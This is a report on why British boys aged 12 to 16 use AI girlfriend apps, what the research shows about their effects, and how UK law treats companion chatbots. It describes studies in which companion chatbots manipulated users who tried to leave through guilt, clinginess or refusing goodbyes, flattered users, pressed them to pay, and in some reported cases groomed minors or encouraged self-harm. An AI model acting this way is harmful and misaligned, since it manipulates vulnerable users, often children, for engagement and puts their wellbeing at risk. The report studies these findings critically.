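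The ASA's *Online ad supply pathway of in app ads that harmfully objectify women* describes its first systematic monitoring of ads in mobile games. The ASA used avatars that mimicked the browsing of different age groups, and banned eight of the almost 6,000 ads they were shown, according to The Independent. This doesn't show how often boys see ads for companion apps, because the ASA was looking for ads that degrade women, and an ad for an AI girlfriend might not do that.

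*Ad-serving protections for teens*, a policy of YouTube's owner, Google, rules out personalised ads on the accounts of under-18s and lists categories that Google may restrict, including dating services and sexual content. The list doesn't include AI companions. Its nearest entry is for adult chat rooms where users talk to strangers, which arguably doesn't cover chatbots. Google has also required advertisers of dating and companionship services to be certified since March 2025, but its *New Dating and Companionship Ads policy and advertiser certification program (March 2025)* (2024) doesn't mention AI companions either.

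Google may well treat Candy AI as a dating service, but a boy who watches YouTube on his father's account could still see ads meant for his father. Some unsuitable AI ads do appear on YouTube. Scottish Legal News' *UK watchdog bans AI advert which ‘objectified and sexualised’ women* reports that in 2026 the ASA banned a YouTube ad for a video app that seemed to offer nude images.

### Signing up and choosing a character

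The number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to figures cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). The research team, mostly at Trinity College Dublin, tested five of the most popular apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed the same script on each app, signing up, trying the free features and then paying. Two researchers independently annotated what happened.

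The audit found 276 instances of "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer or mislead users to benefit the company at the users' expense. The annotators disagreed about 23 of these, often over whether something was manipulative or ordinary marketing. The audit covered only what a new user experiences and left out Candy AI and Character.AI.

The five apps introduce users to companions in different ways. Replika asks the user many questions about what he wants and his mental health. Nomi invites him to describe a character in his own words. Paradot gives each character a job, a home city and a photo gallery, like a profile on a dating site. HiWaifu and Linky offer mostly ready-made characters. The menu in Candy AI's banned ad offered a choice of looks, personality, ethnicity and type of relationship.

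Even boys who look down on the apps can see the appeal of choosing a companion's looks. One told Male Allies UK that having an AI girlfriend was "a really neckbeard thing", meaning something for socially awkward men, but that being able to design her looks had to be a good thing. Adults get the same choice. In *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026), one of the two researchers describes choosing an attractive middle-aged man on Replika and naming him Nate.

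Boys call having an AI partner easier than dating. A boy doesn't have to find a girl who likes him, because the character seems to like him from the start. Rauh and colleagues found that characters repeatedly claimed a connection with the user very soon after the first message.

### How a description becomes a personality

An AI partner's personality comes largely from a piece of text. The app runs on a *language model*, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next in a text. When a boy picks "caring" and "likes football" from a menu, the app can turn his choices into a description such as "You are Alex. You are caring and you love football." The app puts this description before the conversation each time he sends a message, and the model continues the conversation as a caring football fan would.

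Developers call such standing instructions a *system prompt*. According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, these instructions set a model's behaviour, tone, limits and role. The boy sees only Alex, not the system prompt. If he changes "caring" to "sassy", the same model will write differently, starting with the next message.

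A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and the character's description takes up part of that space. The limit is measured in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In an example from SillyTavern, a program for chatting with AI characters, the limit is 2,048 tokens and the description uses 1,000. That leaves about half the space for the conversation, so the model soon loses access to what the user said earlier. Newer models have far more room, but months of conversation can still exceed it.

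### Memories

To get round this limit, apps store facts about the user and feed them back later. Landwehr, Doggett and Weber, in *Memories for Virtual AI Characters*, describe a system that first condenses raw text into short memories, then retrieves the relevant ones when the character needs to reply.

If a boy mentions on Monday that he is dreading a maths test on Friday, the app might save "has a maths test on Friday, nervous". When he opens the app on Friday evening, it adds that line to the model's input, and the model generates a question about how the test went. The app needs only the stored line to do this, whereas a friend would have had to care enough to remember the test.

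John, the 15-year-old from Kent, told Mowbray that his AI girlfriend remembered everything that mattered to him. A boy in *Boys and Bots* gave almost the same reason for using a chatbot, and added that it was always in his pocket and didn't judge him.

Some apps also charge for more memory. Storychat, a character-chat service, says in its guide that a character can hold 8,000 units of text in memory on the free plan and 64,000 on the top subscription. Users can raise this to a million, but deeper memory uses up their paid allowance faster. Character.AI's subscribers can pin twice as many memories as other users, according to Blockchain News. On Paradot, an annotator working with Rauh and colleagues saw a message that the character was forming memories, tapped to read them and got a pitch to upgrade.

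### Agreeable replies

AI companions tend to be "highly affirming and sycophantic", according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. A sycophantic companion flatters users or echoes their opinions. This comes partly from how companies train language models: people compare possible replies, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. People often prefer agreement, so the model learns to agree. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist who studies how AI language draws people in, told Tait that chatbots tend to be positive, readable and coherent, and that the sense of being seen is "all happening on the human side".

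Boys mention the lack of pressure or embarrassment, probably because a chatbot won't laugh at their questions or tell anyone at school. One boy said it was much easier than talking to parents "about certain things". He would get the same benefit from an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT, so this doesn't explain why he would want an AI girlfriend.

It is less clear how far companion apps go in agreeing with users. Neither the Dublin audit nor the Harvard study of goodbyes described below tested this. A fair test would have users state something false or propose something unkind, and count how often each app agreed.

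### What happens when a user says goodbye

The best data on companion apps' replies covers how they respond when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, tested six apps. The researchers had another chatbot, GPT-4o, play the user for four messages, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, a teasing hint of something to come, or a refusal to let the user go.

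| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The average usually quoted from this study is 37.4%, but it leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal duty to the public. The average is 31% with Flourish included. The differences between apps matter more than either average because they show that a companion app can let people leave without a clingy reply. They don't prove that the other companies planned the clingy replies, because the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a clingy character may just be following its creator's description.

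The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and the bot answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent an average of 3.6 messages after saying goodbye, compared with 0.23 after the plain farewell. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the ratio is that high only because hardly anyone in the comparison group wrote anything, and the increase in time was less than a minute and a half.

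People stayed because a hint of something to come made them curious, or because clingy or controlling replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Many remained polite while trying to leave. The participants were 42 on average and had been chatting with the bot for 15 minutes, so a 14-year-old who has been messaging his AI girlfriend for months might react more strongly, or might have learned to ignore such replies.

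The researchers also examined three sets of conversations between people and chatbots, one of them from Flourish, and found that only 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye. If chatbots gave manipulative replies to 37% of those goodbyes, roughly 4% to 9% of chats would be affected. However, longer chats were much more likely to include a goodbye, so the users who talk most would get these replies most often.

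### Reasons to come back, and to pay

All five companion apps in the Dublin audit also nudged users to return regularly, for example with notifications or messages of concern about their absence. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day, and had levels that rose as the "relationship" developed and unlocked new features. Replika's characters kept a diary of what they had supposedly done while the user was away, and some entries seemed designed to get users to talk about themselves.

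Much of this comes from mobile games, which boys already know well. Chambers told Mowbray that boys who have bought a gun or an outfit in *Fortnite* find it normal to pay for things that exist only on a screen. Virtual money makes the real cost harder to follow, and a user with a few coins left over has a reason to return and buy more. Linky had slot-machine games and put its free daily coins on the same screen as its subscription offers.

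Companion apps can use the user's relationship with the character to help make sales. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's character appeared behind the subscription offers and responded warmly when the user bought it something. When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the apps sent replies that expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision.

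John bought pictures, and the charges on his mother's bill rose from £5 or £10 to £50. Mowbray found, however, that paid versions of the apps often cost less than £1 a week. Some companies also charge for conversation. Chai now requires a subscription to chat, according to eSafety.

### How well the reasons fit the design

Each reason boys gave has an obvious source in the way the apps work. Yet most of the apps also have features that undermine the very thing boys like:

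| What boys like | What provides it | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| No expectations or pressure | Agreeable replies | Guilt when the user leaves |
| Deciding when to engage | A character available at any hour | Notifications and daily rewards |
| Easier than dating | A choice of looks and manner, and instant affection | Charges for pictures and gifts |
| Instant replies | A program that answers within seconds | Limits on free use, and video ads before chats |
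| No embarrassment | No human listener | Charges and chat records that parents may find |

A boy who likes deciding when to use the app may have that control in the first week but no longer have it by the third month, because the company has worked hard to make him want to open it.

The match between reasons and features is weaker evidence than it looks, because the boys probably chose their reasons from a list. Chambers had already warned in *Voice of the Boys* about AI girlfriends who can't say no and who listen closely to everything a boy says. If Male Allies UK wrote the options with that in mind, the boys could only confirm an explanation the company already had. An open-ended question would have been a better test, since some boys might have written "boredom" or "my mate showed me". The British results don't include entertainment, a common reason among the American boys Robb and Mann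 surveyed.

Some boys distrust the apps for much the same reasons the researchers do. One told Male Allies UK that AI was "trying to make us have no friends in real life". Another, in the later report, was scared that if everyone used chatbots, nobody would know how to talk to each other.

### Loneliness, places to meet and waiting lists

*Voice of the Boys* instead attributes boys' use of AI to what is missing from their lives. In the school survey, 81% said there weren't enough physical spaces for them, and 72% said there were fewer than there had been three years earlier. They described a field now covered in flats, a youth club that never reopened after the pandemic, and friends who lived too far away. Some 38% had nobody who knew them "really well". One boy said that talking to an AI app made him feel he was not on his own.

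These problems are too common to explain AI partners by themselves. If 81% of boys lack places to meet and only 3% to 5% have an AI partner, nearly all the boys who lack places to meet have no AI partner. Loneliness might still make an AI partner more likely, but researchers would need to compare lonely boys with others to show that. Chambers could make a similar comparison with answers he already has, because the same paper survey asked boys whether anyone knew them really well and whether they were open to an AI friend. He could check whether the roughly 390 boys who answered no to the first question were more open to an AI friend than the rest. Male Allies UK has published only the separate totals for each question.

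The evidence that waiting lists lead boys to use companion apps is even weaker. *Voice of the Boys* says long waits and high costs put people off mental health care, but gives no figures for either. It quotes a boy about a waiting list, but the list was for joining the cadets, not for mental health care.

The charity Internet Matters provides better evidence for the role of circumstances. It found that 71% of children it classed as vulnerable used chatbots, compared with 62% of other children, according to Mowbray. But vulnerable children were nearly three times as likely to use companion-style chatbots. One would expect this if children with unmet needs were looking for company rather than homework help, although a child can be vulnerable without being lonely.

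Individual stories are consistent with this. Simon admitted to his mother that he was lonely. Rob, an American software engineer with an AI girlfriend, told Tait he turned to AI while caring for two sick relatives, and would have gone to lunch with a friend instead if anyone had offered.

The evidence for design is stronger in one respect, because the goodbye experiment changed a single message and people stayed longer. No comparable experiment has tested whether lonely boys stop using AI when they are given a youth club. But design doesn't keep everyone using companions. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, reported by eSafety, 8% had ever used an AI companion and 4% had done so in the past four weeks, so about half of those who had tried one had not used it recently. For AI companions and assistants together, the figures were 79% and 66%, so only about a sixth of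 those who had tried either had not used one recently.

Many children who try companion apps stop using them. The most likely explanation is that advertising and curiosity bring in many boys, most of whom get bored, while those with fewer people to talk to are more inclined to stay and so encounter more of the features that make leaving harder. Some boys also leave because of the chatbot's behaviour. One told Male Allies UK that it had felt like a game at first, but that he stopped when it began suggesting things that "didn't feel right".

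## What is known about the effects on young people

Nobody seems to have measured what having an AI partner does to boys aged 12 to 16. The warnings in the press coverage came mainly from Male Allies UK and from business academics, who offered little evidence. Studies of adults give some support to one warning, that chatbots take time away from being with other people. Researchers have barely tested the claims about social skills, rejection and careers.

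### Whether AI takes the place of friends

Pierluigi Casale, head of AI at the technology institute OPIT, told Royle he feared that some young people would use AI as a substitute for "the messy, demanding work of human connection", though he did not see talking to AI as the problem in itself. Male Allies UK goes further and lists declining contact between boys among its findings, but a single survey can't show a decline.

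Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, calls the same worry "relational displacement". She described it in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* with four co-authors, two of them high-school students. The university's press article, *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), calls the paper a study, but the evidence it describes consists of existing surveys and teenagers' own accounts of, for example, seeking a chatbot's approval after an argument with a partner. The article also says 19% of American teenagers have used chatbots for romance, but that figure includes teenagers who said a friend had done so.

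In Gallup's survey of 15- to 22-year-olds, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than other respondents, according to Gault. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one. AI therefore can't have entirely replaced friends for most companion users, though it may have reduced the time they spend with them.

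### Does loneliness come first?

Lonely people may look for AI companions, or AI companions may make people lonelier. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also lead to both loneliness and the use of AI companions. Gallup's researchers say their survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

A survey could find more loneliness among boys with AI companions even if the companions had no effect on anyone. For example, if 200 of 1,000 boys are lonely, and 10% of the lonely boys have a companion compared with 4% of the others, there are 20 lonely users and 32 who aren't lonely. Then 38% of users are lonely, compared with 19% of boys without a companion.

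The same problem affects the most prominent study of companion users, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. The team, mostly from Stanford University, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 130 of them (12%) gave companionship as their main reason for using it, and they reported lower well-being than the rest. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots most intensively or confided in them most. Yet heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being.

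People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, so some of the gap may have existed before they started using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off survey can't establish cause. The headline of Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), still suggests a causal effect, qualified only by "may".

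Surveying the same people again gives a better idea of whether chatbot use or low well-being came first. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed adult users of Character.AI again after about a year. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and continued use was linked to lower well-being. The link was tiny. In a ranking of 100 people by well-being, someone whose early use was higher than that of 84% of users would, through continued use, end up about one place below an average user.

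Less time with people in person seemed to explain most of this link. But the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so some users may have had little company all along. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people took part again, and both the happiest people and the heaviest users were less likely to return.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tested whether using chatbots for company predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use. They surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who increased their use of chatbots for company later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader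 measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict feeling less connected. Loneliness may therefore be partly a cause of chatbot use and partly a result of it, though Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

### Trials that assign people to use chatbots

A randomised trial tests more directly whether chatbot use affects loneliness or loneliness leads people to use chatbots. If researchers choose at random who talks to a chatbot, each group should start with about the same share of lonely people. A later difference too large to be chance must then come from what the researchers asked people to do.

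In the largest such trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool. After four weeks, these people were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more prone to feeling depressed than the others, and they ate dinner alone more often. They also saw less of their friends and families, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Fréget suggested to her that an AI conversation might sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person less inclined to go out.

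The effects may still have been small, because a trial this big can detect very slight changes. The researchers' plan, registered beforehand as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), was to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from 50th to about 52nd place in a ranking of 100 people by loneliness. The participants also knew which group they were in, and having to find something personal to type every day is different from choosing to message an AI girlfriend.

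Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. The two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

Most of these people had used AI mainly to get things done, not for company. Some said that when they went without it, they asked other people for help. Teenagers likewise told Ha that they asked AI about homework instead of contacting classmates. If losing this kind of contact matters, the loss affects far more boys than the few who have an AI partner.

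Other trials found no harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had some people chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day while others played word games, and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But the trial had only 183 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one the French trial was designed to detect.

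A trial by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI compared text chatbots with voice chatbots, and personal conversations with other kinds (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to loneliness, socialising or dependence on the chatbot. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but this finding has the same weakness as a survey, because they may have used it more because they were already lonely. The trial also couldn't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, since everyone in it used one.

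Other experiments found a benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted with a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. Julian De Freitas, who also led the Harvard study of goodbyes, ran these experiments with adults recruited online, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The chatbot users were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. But the control group's loneliness also fell over the week, so something other than the chatbot must have caused part of the improvement.

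Another study found a benefit that lasted much longer. People who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which new university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

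The students who texted each other had briefly met first, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, so the comparison somewhat favored the human partners over the chatbot. The review also cites an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Result |
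|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Adults recruited online | 7 days | Less lonely after each chat |
| UBC | 296 first-year students | 14 days | No less lonely with a chatbot than with a journal |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 14 days | Less lonely without AI |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people | 21 days | No significant overall effect on social health |
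| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | No significant difference between types of chatbot use |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 28 days | Lonelier with daily personal chats |

Most of these results can be reconciled if a chatbot cheers someone up for an evening but, over a month, displaces company that would have done more good. That wouldn't explain the Replika study, where the benefit was still present after five months. None of the trials tested boys of 12 to 16, who have to see their classmates every weekday. That contact might protect them from the isolation the French adults reported, but they have also had less time to make lasting friendships.

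### Social skills

Alessia Paccagnini, an associate professor at a Dublin business school, told Royle that reading a room and building trust are "muscles you develop through practice", and that the practice requires real people. Boys could plausibly lose this practice if time with an AI partner replaces time with other people, but not if it replaces gaming alone.

The article includes no study of AI partners as evidence. Royle instead cites earlier *Fortune* reports that employers find young workers lacking in social skills. Those workers grew up with smartphones, but few can have grown up with companion apps, because only 16 such apps were active in 2022.

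Two studies of students come closer to the question, but their results conflict. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly more anxious about social situations at the next survey. But the Replika users PsyPost described were less socially anxious and less lonely than the comparison group. Neither result is about social skill itself, since a boy who is nervous at parties can still be a good listener.

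Companions may help some boys practise social skills. In the American survey by Robb and Mann, about a third of the boys who used companions said they had applied social skills from those conversations in real life. These answers were self-reported, however, and may not be accurate.

In a proper test, observers would watch boys handle a disagreement with a stranger at the start of the study and again some months later. An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers give 13-year-olds an AI girlfriend, but it might let them ask boys who already have one to stop using it for a while, as Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to do.

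### Partners who never refuse

Kübler, the business-school academic who saw some career benefits in dating an AI, also told Royle that boys who do so are "unconsciously training themselves to expect relationships that never push back". Chambers has similarly warned about AI girlfriends that can't say no. Ha calls this "maladaptive relational learning". She and her co-authors argue that a boy who gets constant approval from a chatbot may come to expect it from real partners, which could leave him more vulnerable to rejection and to dating violence.

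The evidence is limited. Chambers's account of boys losing their tempers when a real person rejected them is second-hand, and boys did this long before chatbots existed. Some of the adults Zhang and colleagues surveyed worried that chatbots had changed what they expected of real relationships. Those reports are first-hand, but none of the studies described here has measured such a change.

There are also reasons to doubt that the effect would be strong. A boy with an AI girlfriend still hears "no" from his parents, his teachers and his friends. He may also know that the program is designed to please him. Susana Ortega, one of the high-school students who wrote the *Lancet* article with Ha, said of AI that "it's programmed to like you". Knowing this may not fully protect him, though, just as people can be influenced by adverts they recognise as adverts.

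Ha is leading a study that might help settle the question. As of June 2026, she was recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and planned to follow them for 18 months using data from their phones. The data should show whether changes in a teenager's use of AI come before or after trouble in the relationship. But everyone in the study will have a real partner at the start, so it will miss boys who have an AI girlfriend instead of a real one.

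### Careers

The claim about careers depends on the claims about friends and social skills. Paccagnini argues that a boy with an AI partner that never disappoints him has less reason to invest in friendships, and that friendships "open professional doors". Royle supports the idea that contacts matter with two stories, both unrelated to AI, about executives who did well by getting to know the right people.

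Nobody can test this claim yet, because the oldest boys in the British survey were 16 in January 2026. For it to be true, AI partners would have to noticeably reduce boys' friendships or skills, the loss would have to last into adulthood, and employers would have to care about it more than about the boys' other qualities. Existing studies offer weak evidence for the first of these conditions and none for the other two.

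### Teenagers with few people to talk to

The best argument for AI companions is that some teenagers have nobody better to talk to. Despite their worries, Ha and her co-authors think AI could offer useful information and guidance to teenagers who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBT, or can't easily see a counsellor. One teenager told them that AI is "cheaper than a therapist".

Several results suggest some benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a wellness companion improved college students' emotional well-being over six weeks. It also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that, in a large Japanese study of adults, the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among lonely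 people. In a New York pilot described by Osmonbekov, nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Loneliness also fell in De Freitas's control group, which is a reason to be careful with before-and-after results like the pilot's.

The American study of Character.AI users is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that users with few close friends tended to have lower well-being, and found no sign that using chatbots for companionship made up for the lack of close friends.

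The teenagers most drawn to a friendly chatbot may also be the ones most likely to rely on it too much. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents two short conversations about a pupil whose ideas classmates had ignored. In one, the chatbot claimed to care and promised to support the pupil. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings.

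More of the children preferred the warm version, and they rated it higher for emotional closeness (3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8). Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. This is one of the few experiments with children about the same age as the British boys. But the children only read the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how months of talking to a chatbot would affect them.

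### Deaths and other serious harm

Some adolescents have died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. According to Kim and colleagues, the chatbots in the widely reported cases used intimate, highly affirming language and sometimes agreed with the young person's negative thoughts. Zhang and colleagues list incidents in which character-based chatbots groomed underage users or encouraged self-harm or disordered eating.

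These cases show that companies have sold products that responded dangerously to children in crisis, which is a serious failing even if it is rare and most users come to no harm. The cases can't show how often such harm happens. Nor can they show on their own that a chatbot caused a death, since suicide usually has several causes and a young person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

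Studies of average effects are of little help in detecting rare harms. About 6,200 people in the French trial had daily conversations with AI. If a harm affected one user in 100,000, the chance of seeing even one case among them would be about 6%. Researchers would have to learn about such harms from companies' records, coroners and court cases.

Among the conversations in which adult Character.AI users revealed the most about themselves, 18% dealt with suicidal thoughts. The Replika users who credited the app with helping to keep them alive may be right, but a chatbot could still harm other suicidal users, and a survey can't include anyone who died.

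### Earlier alarms about new media

Past alarms about television and video games are some reason to be wary of the current one about chatbots. Zhang and colleagues point out that in research on television, gaming and social media, people's well-being often depends less on how much they use a medium than on how they use it. They found similar results for chatbots. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the evidence, treats dependence on chatbots and their displacement of other people as documented in some groups of users, but not yet measured across whole populations.

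People often reply that AI companions are a different kind of technology. In their follow-up study, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier communication technologies connected people with each other, while a companion can hold someone's attention without another person involved. They add that when one person withdraws, his friends lose company too. In *Boys and Bots*, the boy whose best friend had given up the Xbox for an AI companion described much the same loss.

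This reply works less well for television and single-player games, which also don't require another person. Unlike television, though, an AI partner can bring up the maths test a boy said he was dreading, or send a message urging him to stay when he says goodnight.

The record of earlier technologies is also a reason to doubt the hopeful claims about AI. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews found no conclusive evidence that those technologies reliably reduce loneliness.

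The effect may depend largely on what a boy would otherwise be doing. Six in ten young people in Gallup's survey said they often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely. A boy may lose very little if an AI girlfriend takes up an hour he would have spent on TikTok, but a good deal more if it takes up the hour when his friends are online. The British survey didn't measure which activities the boys' time with AI replaced.

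## Age limits and British law on companion chatbots

British law puts duties on companies and doesn't forbid a 14-year-old boy to have an AI girlfriend. As of December 2026, it sets no general age limit for companion apps. The clearest age limit in force is for pornography, which companies must keep from under-18s. Otherwise, whether a boy of 12 to 16 may use a companion app depends mostly on the company's own rules, which some boys get round.

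### The companies' own rules

The terms of Replika and Candy AI limit use to adults. Character.AI accepted users aged 13 and over, but in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from using open-ended chat, which an AI girlfriend depends on. They can still use some other features, such as making stories with characters.

Character.AI said it would use both its own age-estimation software and outside age-checking services. It has since introduced age checks in Australia, where the online safety regulator had demanded information from it and three other companion services. One of those, Chub AI, blocked all Australian users.

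The British survey took place two months after Character.AI's change. A boy who said he knew someone with an AI partner may have been thinking of a relationship that had ended in November, or of someone who got past the age check or used a different app.

Rules like these don't always work. John was 15 when he made his AI girlfriend on Candy AI, and Simon had several at 13. In a survey by Internet Matters, 32% of children admitted to having bypassed an age check, according to the July part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's response to its consultation on children's lives online. The most common methods were entering a fake date of birth (13% of those aged 9 to 16) and borrowing someone else's account (9%). A face scan that estimates age would stop many of those who enter a fake date of birth, but not a boy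 using an account that his older brother has already verified.

### Why some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 is Britain's main law on harmful online content, and Ofcom enforces it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers three types of service:

- services where users can share messages, images or other content with each other, such as social media
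- services that search more than one website or database
- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot

A chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if it talks only to the user, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. The Act's rules on shared content cover what one user posts and another sees, and no other user is involved when an AI girlfriend writes to a boy.

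Small differences in design can therefore decide whether the law applies. If two apps offer the same character on the same language model, but only one lets users share their chats with each other, that one is covered and the other may not be. The third category mentions images, video and audio but not text, so an app that produces sexual content only as text could apparently avoid the duty to check ages. If the pictures John bought had been pornographic, the company would have had to check that he was an adult.

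Ofcom faced this problem with Grok, a chatbot available on the social network X and in its own app. Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images that Grok had made, but decided in February 2026 not to investigate the company behind the separate app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

DSIT says the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. Services covered by the Act must protect children from material such as instructions for eating disorders. But the most popular chatbots are general-purpose, and many of them search the web. Companion apps have less need to search the web, so they are more likely to fall outside the Act.

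In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether Novi Ltd, which runs an AI character companion chatbot, had the age checks that the Act requires for pornography. The service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK and nearly 6.5 million worldwide, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). A romantic companion app without pornography would not need age checks under this rule.

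### Closing the gap

Parliament has since given ministers the power to bring more chatbots under the Act and to set the detailed rules through regulations, which are quicker to pass than a new Act. The power began as amendment 429A to the Crime and Policing Bill. The law firm CMS described the amendment as a way to make chatbot providers comply with the duties on illegal content. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

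They have not yet used the power. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on which services to include and what to require of them, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which now handles online safety. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies would then have to assess the risk of their chatbots producing illegal content and take steps to reduce it, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

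This would help with the most serious cases, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. It would do little about an ordinary AI girlfriend, because it isn't illegal for a chatbot to tell a 13-year-old that it loves him.

### The planned age limit of 18

Separate government plans do deal with age. The government consulted on children's lives online from 2 March to 26 May 2026 and announced its main decisions on 15 June. The best known is a ban on social media companies offering their services to under-16s. The June part of DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) sets out two rules for chatbots. Under-18s will not be able to use chatbots whose "primary purpose" is to provide sexual relationships. General chatbots will stay open to children, but users will have to prove they are adults to use any sexually explicit features.

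In July DSIT added that chatbots must make under-18s take regular breaks. An expert panel will advise on their length and frequency. A forced break could counter the clingy replies that De Freitas and colleagues found, because the chat would stop regardless of what the character said. It would do less to counter a notification sent ten minutes later saying that the character missed the user.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
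|---|---|
| Age checks for pornography, including from chatbots | In force since July 2025 |
| Duties on illegal content for more chatbots | Consultation open, regulations due in 2027 |
| No under-18s on mainly sexual chatbots | Announced in June, regulations due by July 2027 |
| Compulsory breaks for under-18s | Announced in July, regulations due by July 2027 |
| No under-16s on social media | Due to start in spring 2027 |

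How much the age limit affects boys with AI partners will depend on how a sexual chatbot is defined. An app's characters might flirt, say they love the user and ask about his day, but never become sexual. Providing sexual relationships is arguably not that app's primary purpose, so a 14-year-old could keep using it. But Pinsent Masons' *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed* describes the limit as applying to chatbots that act as a "romantic companion" or have "similar intimate functionalities", which would probably include the same app.

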